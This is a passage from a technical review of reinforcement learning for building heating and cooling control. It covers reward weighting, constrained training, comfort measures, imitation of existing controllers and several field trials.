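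A monthly maximum is awkward for RL, because the return adds up rewards from many steps. One way around this is to charge only for new records:

ΔP_t = max(0, P_t − M)

P_t is the current demand and M is the highest demand so far that month. The increases in M add up to the month's final peak. At $10 per kilowatt, if the previous peak was 40 kW, the first 15 minutes at 45 kW add $50 to the demand charge, although the extra energy costs only 19 cents. Another 15 minutes at 45 kW adds nothing to the demand charge. The policy has to observe M to distinguish these two situations.

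No bill lists a price for cold occupants or stale air, so somebody has to choose one, and published rewards often make that choice hard to see. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, use a common form:

r = −(1 − ω) λ_P P − ω λ_C C

P is the plant's power, C is the distance from the comfort limits, ω is the weight on comfort, and the two λs scale the terms to similar sizes. The trade-off between energy and comfort depends on both ω and the λs, so setting ω to 0.5 does not necessarily weight the two equally.

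*Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (Jang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar reward with equal weights, measuring comfort by the predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD). With scaling factors of 0.0001 per watt and 0.1 per percentage point, one point of PPD carries the same penalty as 1 kW. The comfort penalty applies only when people are present and PPD is above 20%, but it then applies to the whole percentage. Going from 20 to 21% therefore adds the same penalty as 21 kW of demand, in a simulated building of 464 m². This reward favours saving energy by keeping PPD just under 20%, where almost one occupant in five would be uncomfortable.

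*Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) equates a 1% improvement in comfort with 300 W. Stating the trade-off in these units lets a driver judge whether it is reasonable, which few people outside the project could do with a scaling factor of 0.0001.

A single term can also contain its own weights. In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024), the temperature penalty for each zone is a weighted sum of a bell-shaped curve and a trapezoid, and another weight determines how much energy use counts. *Building2Building* tries to make one weight work in many buildings by dividing each term by a constant that depends on the building type and on how a baseline policy performs there. It notes that performance is highly sensitive to the weights and that good ones are hard to choose.

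Engineers often choose reward weights by trial and error. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by E. Togashi that covered 79 studies and found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) cites the same review for the finding that most rewards are specific to one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates. An engineer who moves a controller to a new building may therefore have to repeat the trials, even if the policy could adapt.

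### Where a reward can go wrong

When a policy leaves people uncomfortable, the reward may put too little weight on comfort, but other faults can cause similar discomfort. Doubling the comfort weight and retraining helps to tell them apart. The table shows what would happen in a hypothetical office in winter.

| Fault | What happens in the office | After doubling the comfort weight |
|---|---|---|
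| Badly chosen weight | The office stays at 17 °C because heating costs more than the penalty | The office gets warmer |
| Poor proxy for comfort | The sensor hangs near a radiator, and people sit by cold windows | The temperature at the sensor improves, but people may stay cold |
| Omitted cost | The policy shuts the outdoor-air damper, and the air becomes stale | The damper stays shut, since outdoor air is cold |
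| Loophole | The policy makes an occupied office look empty | The policy has more reason to use the trick |

The loophole in the last row could arise if the software estimates occupancy from carbon dioxide and counts discomfort only when people are present. The policy can run the fans on outdoor air to dilute the carbon dioxide until the software registers an empty room, then leave the heating off without a penalty. This can happen even if the reward's formula and weight are reasonable, because the policy can influence a measurement that the designers treated as a fact about the building.

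Air quality is easy to leave out of a reward because temperature readings don't capture it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two Norwegian non-residential buildings in which poor air quality scored 9 out of 10 as a factor in comfort, and uncomfortable temperature scored 8. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), the policy sets the ventilation intensity as well as the heating and cooling setpoints, but the reward counts only energy and thermal discomfort. This reward gives the policy no reason to protect the air supply, but the policy can't turn the ventilation off because the designers allow only values from 0.3 to 0.5.

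A reward can also leave out equipment wear. In the simulated Darmstadt factory, the policy started the heat and power units about three and a half times as often per hour of operation as the old rules did. Unless the reward penalizes starts, a policy that saves a little fuel by repeatedly stopping and restarting a machine will score higher than one that leaves it running.

Zaregarizi and Yavari used a reward that counted only electricity use to train policies for five simulated homes with batteries and air conditioners in CityLearn. Compared with CityLearn's rule-based controller, the policies raised the daily peak by 46% and made hour-to-hour changes in demand 2.4 times as large. They also used 20% more electricity, so they had evidently not learned their own task within the 50,000 training steps. The high peaks may therefore come from incomplete learning rather than from the missing reward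 terms, and the experiment can't show how much those terms mattered.

If a reward contains only penalties and an episode ends whenever a temperature leaves its permitted range, a policy can score well by failing quickly, because the penalties end too. The car-cabin paper prevents this by treating an out-of-range state as permanent and giving it the worst possible penalty. The hotel controller's reward had a different weakness, since it could give a closed valve a good score.

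### How a small change in weight can turn a cold room warm

A reward with only two terms is enough to show why weights are hard to tune:

r = −(energy + w × violation)

Energy is in kilowatt-hours, the violation is in kelvin-hours, and w is in kilowatt-hours per kelvin-hour. The example room from earlier loses 0.20 kW per degree of indoor-outdoor difference, so keeping it one degree warmer for an hour takes an extra 0.2 kWh of heat. Suppose an electric heater supplies that heat, and without extra heating the room would accumulate 10 kelvin-hours of violation in a day from being too cold. The heater would use 2 kWh to prevent all of it.

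The extra heating adds 2 to the energy penalty and removes 10w from the cold penalty, so it lowers the total penalty only when w is greater than 0.2. At w = 0.19, the penalty is 1.9 for a cold room and 2.0 for a warm one, so the best policy leaves the room cold. At w = 0.21, the penalty for a cold room rises to 2.1, so the best policy removes all the cold. Increasing the weight by about 10% therefore changes the best policy from no extra heating to full comfort.

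No weight makes a half-warm room the single best choice. If the policy avoids x kelvin-hours of cold, the total penalty is

0.2x + w(10 − x) = 10w + (0.2 − w)x

This is a straight line in x, so its lowest point is at x = 0 or x = 10, except when w = 0.2, where the line is flat and every x gives the same value. The sudden switch depends on the assumption that each kelvin-hour takes the same energy to avoid and carries the same penalty.

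In a real building the last few kelvin-hours usually cost more to avoid. To have the room warm at eight, the heater must start while nobody is there to benefit, and some of that early heat leaks out before people arrive. A heat pump also becomes less efficient when it has to produce hotter water. Suppose the cost starts at 0.1 kWh for the first kelvin-hour and rises steadily to 0.3 kWh for the last, which again makes 2 kWh in total. The best policy keeps heating until the next kelvin-hour costs more than w:

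w = 0.1 + 0.02x

With a weight of 0.19 it avoids 4.5 kelvin-hours, and with 0.21 it avoids 5.5. Now the weight adjusts comfort gradually.

The shape of the penalty also affects how the policy divides discomfort among rooms. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) adds up the degrees outside a band from 20 to 26 °C in eight zones. Under this linear penalty, one room eight degrees too cold counts the same as eight rooms each one degree too cold. *Building2Building* squares each zone's deviation from its target, so the one very cold room would count eight times as much as the other eight combined. A policy trained with the linear penalty could leave a room cold because it is expensive to heat, such as one at the end of a draughty corridor.

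Model mismatch can also make a weight that works in the simulator too low for the real room. If the real room loses 0.26 kW per degree, as in the earlier example, heating increases the reward only when w exceeds 0.26. With w set to 0.23, the room would stay warm in the simulator. In the real room, the reward would be higher when the occupants were left cold, and a policy that continued to learn there could eventually stop heating the room.

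### Twelve weights in one simulated house

Liebeskind and colleagues used BOPTEST, a public set of detailed building simulators for comparing controllers, to measure how much the weight matters. They simulated a single-zone house of 192 m² in Brussels, which had underfloor heating supplied by a heat pump and no cooling. The controller set how hard the compressor worked every 15 minutes. The comfort limits were centred on 22.5 °C and tighter when the family was at home.

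The team tested these limits in soft and hard forms, combining each with MPC and with two RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). A soft limit allows violations but adds w times the violation to the quantity being minimised. Under a hard limit, the controller must minimise energy without any violation. For the soft limits, they tried twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. Because their formula scales energy by floor area and a reference rate, a weight of w in this house corresponds to 4w kWh per kelvin-hour, so the weights ranged from 0.08 to 8 kWh per kelvin-hour.

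At the lowest weights, not heating at all scored best. Over a two-week test, the violation then reached 2,390 kelvin-hours, an average of about seven degrees outside the limits. MPC started heating between w = 0.07 and w = 0.11, and the RL policies started at lower weights. Most of the change in energy and comfort came between about w = 0.05 and w = 0.4. In that range, the same weight could give quite different results with different algorithms, so a weight that suits MPC may be wrong for RL even in the same house.

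The table shows energy use and violations with the largest soft weight and with hard limits, averaged over three two-week tests outside summer.

| Algorithm | Soft, w = 2: energy, kWh/m² | Soft: violation, K·h | Hard: energy, kWh/m² | Hard: violation, K·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 2.76 | 12.7 |

Changing from soft to hard limits raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by 30% and 33% for the two RL algorithms. With soft limits and a weight of w = 2, the three algorithms' energy use differed by at most 2%. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does for this problem.

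But the 2% refers to energy alone, and at that weight both RL algorithms had about twice MPC's violations. Under hard limits, SAC used 22% more energy than MPC and kept the house less comfortable. MPC had the advantage of forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, estimates of hidden temperatures such as those of the walls, and a model built from data produced by the same simulator. All controllers had perfect weather forecasts. So the study doesn't show that the algorithms are interchangeable, but it does show that if two controllers use different weights, a difference in their energy use may have little to do with the algorithms. The Indiana trial, for instance, compared an MPC controller and an RL controller that weighed discomfort differently.

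The study also shows that each further improvement in comfort takes much more energy as the comfort requirement tightens. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding another kelvin-hour took between 0.08 and 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from w = 2 to the hard limit took about 13 kWh per kelvin-hour for MPC, 25 for SAC and 75 for DDPG. A designer who writes "no violations" in effect accepts this trade-off for the homeowners, few of whom would choose to use 75 kWh to make their house one degree warmer for an hour. The exact figures apply to one simulated house in one climate, but a similar increase probably occurs more widely, because many heating systems have to start early or work inefficiently to remove the last short periods of cold.

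### Letting the training find the weight

Designers can state how much discomfort they will tolerate and let the program work out a weight. The mathematical form for this is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second running total to the usual one, so that each step produces a reward r and a separate cost c. Here the reward is minus the energy and the cost is the comfort violation. The policy π must solve

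maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected discounted sum of rewards, J_c is the expected discounted sum of violations, and d is the amount of violation the designers allow.

Lagrangian training turns this back into a problem with a single score:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ has the same job as the weight w, but the program adjusts it during training. It alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ:

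λ ← clip(λ + η (Ĵ_c − d), 0, λ_max)

Ĵ_c is the current estimate of the violation, η is the step size, and the clip keeps λ between zero and a maximum. λ rises when the policy exceeds its allowance for comfort violations, so discomfort is penalized more heavily. It falls when the policy stays within the allowance, so energy savings carry more weight.

In the room where each further kelvin-hour of cold takes more energy to avoid, suppose the designers allow 2 of the 10 kelvin-hours and ignore discounting. The policy then has to avoid 8, and λ settles at 0.1 + 0.02 × 8 = 0.26 kWh per kelvin-hour without the designers having to guess it. In the linear version of the room, λ tends to oscillate around 0.2. When λ is just below 0.2, the best policy leaves the room cold, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.2, the best policy removes all the cold, and λ falls again. Some variants of the method damp these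 swings.

The update acts like the integral part of a feedback loop. It adds up past error, so it keeps growing when the error can't be removed. Liebeskind and colleagues used it for their hard limits, with d set to zero. Some of their simulated periods began with the house already outside its limits, so every possible policy had some violation and the update could only push λ upwards. In all ten training runs, λ rose to its maximum of 100 and stayed there, much as the valve's integral term grew all night while the plant was off.

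The results therefore depended on the maximum the researchers had chosen. An ordinary weighted DDPG policy trained at w = 100 used 2.5% more energy than the Lagrangian one, a difference within the variation between runs. A positive allowance would have let λ settle, but it would have changed the specification to permit some discomfort. MPC instead used a penalty weight of 1,000 to impose its hard limit. If a penalty is linear, any weight above a certain threshold gives the same solution as a true hard limit, provided the limit is achievable.

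Lagrangian training can spare engineers the search for a weight in each building and climate. It also lets owners discuss the comfort allowance in physical units, such as two kelvin-hours a day. Someone still has to choose the comfort limits, the hours that count and the size of the allowance, and then convert the allowance to a discounted sum for use in the formula. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Liebeskind and colleagues used for violations, a room that is always 0.1 °C outside its limits has a J_c of about 10.

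The constraint also applies only on average. An allowance of 14 kelvin-hours per fortnight permits a deviation of one degree for an hour every day, or of two degrees for seven hours on a single cold night. Mild training weeks can also compensate for cold ones. If the owner objects to any very cold night, the designers need a separate limit for that.

Other methods still require a judgement about priorities, but at a different step. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, let the weights for comfort and energy vary with outdoor temperature, and tested this in two BOPTEST buildings. This could help where one fixed weight suits January but not April, though somebody must still choose how the weights vary. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a zone controller that first computes a set of solutions in which no objective can improve without making another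 worse, then picks one by a rule for balancing the interests involved. A building owner could make that choice instead, by picking an acceptable combination of energy and discomfort from a curve like the one Liebeskind and colleagues drew from their twelve weights.

### What counts as comfort

All of these methods need a number for discomfort, and designers mostly choose between a PPD formula and a temperature range set by occupants or a standard. PPD covers more of what people feel, but most buildings measure only one or two of its six inputs. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* uses a simple temperature range because its testbed has no sensors for the other inputs.

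Designers who use PPD anyway have to assume the missing inputs. Zaregarizi and Yavari based a reward on the predicted mean vote (PMV), the score from which PPD is calculated. They fixed the air speed and activity level, and assumed light clothing from June to September and clothing twice as warm in other months. Under ISO 7730, the most comfortable office temperature is roughly 24.5 °C in summer clothing of this kind and 22 °C in winter clothing. A reward that changes its clothing assumption by date would therefore raise the target temperature by more than two degrees on 1 June, whatever people were wearing.

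Their simulator also did not provide indoor temperature, so they used outdoor temperature in the PMV comfort formula. Heating or cooling a building can't change the outdoor temperature, so this comfort term gave the policy little or no information about whether it was keeping people comfortable. Compared with a reward that used the same weights and a simple temperature penalty, the PMV version did slightly worse on cost, carbon, electricity use, ramping and peak demand, none of which measures comfort. The study shows that a standard formula is easy to put into a reward, but not whether the occupants would benefit.

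Even with good measurements, a policy can reach the same PMV in ways that feel different. *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning* (2024) describes a policy that learned to blow air faster instead of cooling it as much. The paper presents this as a sign of superior intelligence and reports 6.2% higher energy cost savings than RL methods that adjust only the air temperature. The saving can be legitimate, because moving air does cool people. But PMV describes the body as a whole, and ISO 7730 treats draughts separately, so someone with a vent above their neck might object to the draught even when PMV is neutral.

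PPD is also a prediction about a large group. A PPD of 10% means that about 20 of 200 people in a lecture hall are predicted to be uncomfortable, but it can't identify which of two occupants in a house is cold. Averaging PPD over time can also hide periods of discomfort. A home at 5% for four-fifths of the day and 30% for the rest averages 10%, the limit that the Indiana MPC controller aimed for.

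A stated temperature preference avoids most of these assumptions. It needs only a thermometer, and occupants can correct it themselves. However, a thermostat setting is only partial evidence of what people want, and the Indiana occupants complained twice when the measured temperature matched their own setpoint. Someone who chooses 18 °C for the night may mean "save energy while we sleep" and still want a warmer room when awake at two in the morning. Preferences also change with the season. One adaptive comfort formula that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give puts the neutral indoor temperature at

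T_n = 0.31 T_rm + 17.8

where T_rm is a running average of the outdoor temperature. It gives 20.9 °C when that average is 10 °C, and about 25.6 °C when it is 25 °C.

For a home or a private office, a stated temperature range is usually the better starting point, because the thermometer is already there and the person affected can change the range. PPD is easier to justify in a large shared space that has humidity and air-speed sensors, where no single person's preference should set the temperature. In both settings, operators can check the choice by recording complaints and manual thermostat changes and keeping them out of the reward. If the comfort score improves while people override the controller more often, the reward is a poor measure of their comfort.

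## Making the controller behave as operators and occupants expect

A policy can earn a high reward and still behave in ways that make the people responsible for a building switch the controller off. Behaviour alignment means that the controller acts in ways those people would accept, including in situations the reward doesn't cover.

HVAC researchers mostly use other terms for this. Liu, Balaji and colleagues, in *Safe HVAC Control via Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy safe if it stays close to the existing rules and doesn't try random setpoints. Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, object that experts can't question existing RL agents about their decisions. Goldfeder and colleagues write about operator trust and unpredictable behaviour. In RL, "behaviour policy" means only the policy that produced the recorded data, which in a building is usually the incumbent controller.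 A method that keeps a new policy close to the behaviour policy therefore usually keeps it close to the old controls, even if operators and occupants dislike them.

### Permitted, well rewarded and still unwelcome

When a valve feeds heating pipes in a concrete ceiling, alternating it between 40% and 60% every five minutes delivers about as much heat as holding it at 50%, because the concrete smooths out the difference. If the reward counts only energy and comfort, it gives the policy no incentive to hold the valve steady, although a technician will prefer that to a valve that moves 288 times a day.

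Designers can add a penalty for movement, as Ali and colleagues did for their hotel controller. In shadow mode, the controller's proposals for fan-coil units, a type it had never trained on, still jumped between fully open and fully closed. Even a sensible reward has little influence on behaviour in situations that training rarely covers. Suppose a policy wastes 5 kWh an hour in a situation that arises for six hours a year, in a building that uses 20,000 kWh a year for heating. The waste is only 0.15% of the total, so it will barely affect training, but a caretaker who finds an empty office at 26 °C on a Sunday will remember it.

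Night heating raises a different problem because it may be correct. One rule-based controller in Dübendorf starts heating between 3:00 and 4:00 in the morning if the office is at least 1 °C below its lower limit, between 4:00 and 5:00 if it is at least 0.5 °C below, and after 5:00 if it is below the limit at all. An operator who finds the heating on at 3:30 can check the thermometer and see why. A neural network with 23 inputs might start heating at the same time because of a cold forecast or a faulty sensor, and the operator would see the same open valve either way. A safety limit doesn't help, since heating a room to 21 °C is always permitted. Banning heating before 5:00 would also prevent the preheating needed on cold mornings.

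A policy can undo manual overrides even when every command is within its limits. Someone working late raises the setpoint from 20 to 22 °C, and at the next step the policy sets it back to 20 because the schedule lists the room as empty. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues built lets a valve move at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle from the last command executed, whether that command came from the policy or an operator. If an operator opened a valve to 80%, the policy would need half an hour to bring it back to 20%. This slows the reversal but doesn't prevent it, so someone still has to decide how long a manual setting should last.

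During the trials described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but found it very difficult to list every unacceptable one in advance. The plant's records are a partial substitute for such a list, since they show what people have already tolerated.

### Copying the incumbent first

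Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use those records. Engineers log each state s and the action a that the incumbent took in it. They then train a neural network π with parameters θ to give the same action in the same state, by minimising

loss(θ) = average of (π_θ(s) − a)²

Training the copy is ordinary curve fitting and needs no reward or simulator. Once the copy is good enough, it takes control of the plant, and RL begins adjusting it to increase reward.

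Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, tested this approach in an office in Dübendorf. The team came from ETH Zurich and the Politecnico di Torino. The Dübendorf rules described above ran the ceiling heating for 15 days in November 2023, always with the valve fully open or fully closed. A network trained on 80% of those records accounted for about 97% of the variation in valve position in the rest. It then controlled the valve from 23 February to 7 March 2024 while learning online with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits each update. PPO compares how likely the new and old policies are to take a recorded action:

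ratio = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

In this study, raising the ratio above 1.1 for a good action or lowering it below 0.9 for a bad one did not increase the training objective any further.

Silvestri and colleagues ran the other controllers in a calibrated digital twin of the office, not in the office itself, using the weather and occupancy recorded during those two weeks. They also replayed the policy's actual valve positions through the twin, so that the twin's errors would affect every controller. In the twin, the policy used 37.4 kWh of heating energy, close to the 37.9 kWh measured in the office. In this comparison, the policy used 41% less energy than the rules it had copied, with 43% smaller temperature violations. Compared with a version of the rules that had a narrower temperature range, the reductions were 38% and 13%.

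A proportional-integral loop had violations 58% smaller than the policy's but used about 45% more energy. By that figure, the loop would still use less energy than either set of rules, yet Silvestri and colleagues describe it as the least efficient of the four controllers, so either the figure or the description must be wrong.

The team credits the savings largely to online learning. This is doubtful, because the policy collected two days of data (576 five-minute steps) before each update, so two weeks allowed about seven updates, all of them small. The rules the policy had copied often overheated the office because the concrete kept releasing heat after the valve closed, while the policy kept the room nearer its lower limit. Some of that difference may have come from imperfect copying or from the random variation that PPO adds to its actions. The comparison did not include a run of the cloned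 policy without further learning, which would have helped to separate these causes.

The policy also showed two of the faults that behaviour alignment is meant to prevent. It changed the valve position at almost every step, which could shorten the valve's life, and the team suggests penalising valve movement. Around the sixth and seventh days, it also left the heating off while people were in the office and the temperature was below the limit, when the original rules would have opened the valve. Silvestri and colleagues think the policy had learned to rely on the occupants' body heat to warm the room. Evidently, a copy that matches 97% of the variation can still break the most basic rule in unusual conditions.

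Copying removed the need for a simulator in training, but the team still built one, the digital twin, to evaluate the result. Validation, monitoring and refinement took about 40% of the implementation time.

### A copy that engineers can read

Silvestri and colleagues believed that nobody had used imitation learning in a real building before. But Ali and colleagues list an earlier controller, Gnu-RL, as having run in a laboratory setting while learning online. The 2019 conference paper *Gnu-RL* calls the controller "precocial", a biology term for animals that can walk soon after birth.

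Gnu-RL's policy is a small planner instead of an ordinary neural network. It contains a model of the building and a cost function, and it chooses each action by solving a planning problem, as MPC does. The planner is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a slight change in any model parameter would change the chosen action. The program can therefore train the planner to imitate the existing controller by comparing the planner's actions with the recorded ones and adjusting the parameters to reduce the difference. According to TU Delft's *Gnu-RL*, a summary of the method, the controller then continues to improve in the building with a policy gradient, which shifts the parameters towards actions that earned more reward. Chen and colleagues' method requires no prior information beyond the existing controller's records.

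An engineer can check such a policy for errors because its parameters have physical meanings, although readable parameters do not guarantee that the policy is correct. The team that ran a modified Gnu-RL controller in the Indiana house could see that the learned effect of sunshine had become negative. That error would have been much harder to find if it had been spread over thousands of neural-network weights.

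### Does imitation lock in old mistakes?

A cloned policy copies the incumbent controller's actions but not the reasons for them. If a technician once set a timer two hours early and forgot about it, the copy will start two hours early too. The incumbent can also perform poorly overall. In simulations by Goldfeder and colleagues, settings held constant for a week beat the building's own schedule. Nweye and colleagues found, also in simulations, that learning for longer from simplified rules risked making long-run results worse.

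Imitation also limits what the controller can learn next, because a policy that closely follows the old rules produces data with little information about the effects of other actions. The developers of the commercial cooling controller had less than a year of records from a fully deterministic rule-based system, in which many actions never changed. Models trained on these records often predicted energy use from the weather and the building's load alone, regardless of the action. The team came to prefer data from its own controller, which had tried a wider range of actions.

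Imitation is useful because it gives the controller a tolerable start. In the same trials, the facility managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks. The plant produced about 300 records a day, so three weeks yielded roughly 6,000 examples, far fewer than the 100,000 steps that Zhao and colleagues needed in simulation. Operators of an occupied building will probably keep a policy that copies mediocre rules running that long, since they already know the faults it inherits, but they are unlikely to keep one that starts from random actions.

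A controller trained to imitate the existing one also copies its faults, and it can correct them only if it keeps learning afterwards. Otherwise the building has an expensive copy of its old controller. Further learning brings some unfamiliar behaviour, so the owner still has to decide how much of it to accept in exchange for improvement.

A learned controller can also imitate an optimiser instead of the existing controller. *MILP-based Imitation Learning for HVAC control* (2020) uses a mathematical optimiser to calculate the best heating or cooling power for past days, when the outdoor temperatures are already known. A neural network then learns to reproduce those decisions from the current temperatures, the electricity price and the time of day. This avoids copying the existing controller's faults, but the optimiser needs a model of the building. Operators have also never seen the optimiser's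 behaviour before, so the approach loses much of the familiarity that made imitation attractive.

### Charging the policy for each departure

Instead of copying first and learning freely afterwards, designers can penalise departures throughout. Suppose the known action is a valve position and the policy departs from it by d percentage points. If the policy's model predicts a benefit of g for each point and the penalty is b·d², the policy maximises

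g·d − b·d²

The slope of this expression is g − 2b·d. Setting it to zero gives the departure that the policy will choose:

d = g / (2b)

With g = 0.4 and b = 0.02, the policy departs by 10 points. Doubling b to 0.04 reduces this to 5.

Suppose the model predicts the same benefit in two situations. The prediction is correct on a cool afternoon, when closing the valve by 10 points gains 4 units. It is wrong in a crowded meeting room, where each point loses 0.4 units, so the same departure loses 4. Doubling b halves both departures, which reduces the gain and the loss to 2 units each. Because the formula uses the predicted benefit and not the true one, no value of b would allow the useful departure and block the harmful one.

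A strong penalty can still be worthwhile, because harm often grows faster than the departure. Occupants may not notice a valve that is 10 points off but complain at 20. However, some useful departures look odd. The commercial cooling controller sometimes made its condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, colder than the old rules did. This used more power at the towers but saved even more at the chillers. A penalty based only on distance from the old rules would have discouraged it.

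Its developers instead trained several neural networks on the same data and penalized only the actions on which their predictions disagreed. An unfamiliar action could still be chosen if all the networks predicted that it would save energy. This works only if the predictions tend to disagree when they are wrong. If an action never changed in the training records, the networks may all ignore it, and their predictions about changing it will then agree but be wrong.

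Designers also have to choose which behaviour the policy must stay close to. Ali and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the learning policy's action and that of a reference policy already deployed in shadow mode. If the reference changes with every update, the penalty limits each step but not the total drift. Ten updates of 5 points in the same direction would move a valve 50 points from where it started. The live version of their system therefore uses a fixed earlier policy as the reference. When they replayed sixty days of hotel data to a version without this penalty, its proposals drifted 49 to 90 points from the incumbent's. That version also lacked two corrections to its value estimates, so it is unknown how much of the drift came from removing the penalty.

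### A week in fifteen rooms' worth of history

Liu and colleagues published the clearest field test of this idea in 2022. They started with a year of records, logged every nine minutes, from fifteen rooms on three floors of a campus building. Their policy controlled each room's temperature setpoint and airflow, and its reward penalised energy use and distance from a neutral comfort score.

Their method builds on batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a form of offline RL. One network learns which actions appear in the records for a given state and proposes similar ones. A second may adjust each proposal slightly, in this case by at most 2.5% of the action's range. Value networks then pick the proposal with the highest expected return. To this, Liu and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the policy's own previous version, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

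KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(a) · ln[new(a) / old(a)]

The sum runs over the possible actions and is zero if the two policies are identical. Suppose the old policy opens a damper with probability 0.9. A new policy that opens it with probability 0.8 has a divergence of 0.04, and one that opens it with probability 0.5 has a divergence of 0.51. Making the change in probability four times as large makes the penalty more than eleven times as large, so the penalty behaves much like b·d².

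The team ran the trial between 28 September and 19 October 2021. Each algorithm controlled three rooms, one per floor, for 1,000 steps, or just over six days. The competing algorithms were BCQ itself, BEAR and pessimistic Q-learning (PQL), which also restrict departures from recorded behaviour. For comparison with the existing rules, the team used the five past weeks with the most similar outdoor temperatures.

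| Controller | Energy use (existing rules = 1) | Average distance from neutral comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 1.000 | 0.163 |
| BCQ with the added penalty | 0.833 | 0.31 |
| BCQ | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| PQL | 1.097 | 0.613 |
| BEAR | 1.813 | 0.617 |

The new method used 16.7% less energy than the existing rules. Liu and colleagues also report a 7.2% reduction against BCQ, but that is a percentage of the rules' energy use, with BCQ at 90.5% and the new method at 83.3%. As a percentage of BCQ's energy use, the saving is 8.0%.

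Average comfort was further from neutral under the new method (0.31 points) than under the rules (0.163), though still within the usual limit of 0.5. This comparison is weak. The comfort scores came from a statistical model with a typical error of about 1.1 points, much larger than the difference between the two averages. The energy figures are estimates from heat-transfer equations. The building records the team describes end in June 2018, so if the comparison weeks came from them, more than three years of changes in how people used the rooms could account for part of the energy saving. The comparison with BCQ is stronger because the algorithms ran in neighbouring rooms during the same period.

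PQL and BEAR were also designed to stay near recorded behaviour, yet PQL used 10% more energy than the rules and BEAR used 81% more. Restricting departures was not enough to make a policy as good as the incumbent. Allowing larger departures by raising the maximum adjustment from 2.5% to 5% of the range did not improve the average reward. At 10%, the policy performed poorly for about 700 steps, more than four days of an occupied week.

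### Replacing the policy with a schedule

Operators may accept a policy's advice more easily if they never have to run the policy. Policy extraction turns its decisions into something they can read. Goldfeder and colleagues describe a workflow in which engineers feed the coming week's weather forecast to a simulated building and train an agent for that week. They then run the agent through the simulated week, record its actions and average them over fixed intervals. The result is a table of setpoints and times that an operator can check, edit and enter into the BMS.

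Goldfeder and colleagues measured how much performance this averaging loses. They ran their July-trained agent on four later simulated two-week periods. For each period, they averaged its two control signals over intervals of two, four and eight hours and a whole week, then ran the resulting schedules in the same weather. Eight-hour intervals reduce the 2,688 choices the agent makes in two weeks, at fifteen-minute steps, to 84 numbers. Intervals of up to eight hours lost very little of the agent's advantage over the building's existing schedule.

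Buildings respond slowly, so averaging a policy's output over time can remove much of its detail. But averaging can also create behaviour that puzzles operators. If a policy leaves the heating off from midnight to four and then runs it at 4 kW until eight, an eight-hour average gives 2 kW throughout. The total heat is the same, but the room is warm at two in the morning and loses some of that heat before anyone arrives.

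The test also used the same weather to make and judge each schedule. A real schedule would depend on a forecast, and Goldfeder and colleagues did not test what happens when the forecast is wrong. A fixed schedule can't respond to an unexpectedly cold day, although the thermostats and feedback loops below it still can.

A conditional rule would keep some of the policy's ability to respond. For instance, an engineer could write the FLEXLAB policy's use of outdoor air for cooling as a single line: open the damper if the outdoor air is cooler than the room and dry enough. Anyone reading that line can understand it, predict what the damper will do and challenge the rule. This works when a policy's advantage comes from one or two behaviors, but a rule will lose more of the advantage when it depends on many small decisions about storage and prices.

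### Trust is mostly assumed

Goldfeder and colleagues justify policy extraction partly by operators' reluctance to use opaque controllers, but they do not measure that reluctance. Chen and colleagues offer similar reasoning for Gnu-RL. The assumption is plausible, but neither paper shows that operators would accept a readable controller more often, or keep it running longer, than an opaque one that performs equally well.

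The commercial cooling trials provide more direct evidence, though it comes from the developers and not from the facility managers. The developers predicted energy use over a fixed number of hours instead of using a discounted sum, partly because the managers found a fixed period easier to understand. The BMS also allowed a safe switch back to the old rules. Both choices suggest that the managers' confidence influenced the design, but they don't show how confident the managers were.

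Evidence from occupants is also weak. In the Indiana house, the single household made three complaints. In Dübendorf, Silvestri and colleagues judged comfort by room temperature. In the campus trial, Liu and colleagues calculated it from a model that assumed summer clothing and full rooms. None of these measures can show whether people found the controller's behaviour strange.

Researchers could start by counting manual overrides, provided that they also count them under the old controls. A month without overrides might mean that everyone was satisfied or that people had given up and opened a window. The counting would also have to continue for a long time. If there were ten overrides in one month under the old controls and twenty in the next under the policy, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, even if each override were an independent event. A trial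 of a week or two, like those in Dübendorf and on the campus, could detect only a very large change in how often people intervene.

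## Keeping a live plant within its limits

Operators can override a controller only after they notice a problem, and some damage happens before then. If a policy closes the hot-water valve of an air-handling unit on a freezing night as an exploratory action, the coil may freeze and split before anyone arrives in the morning.

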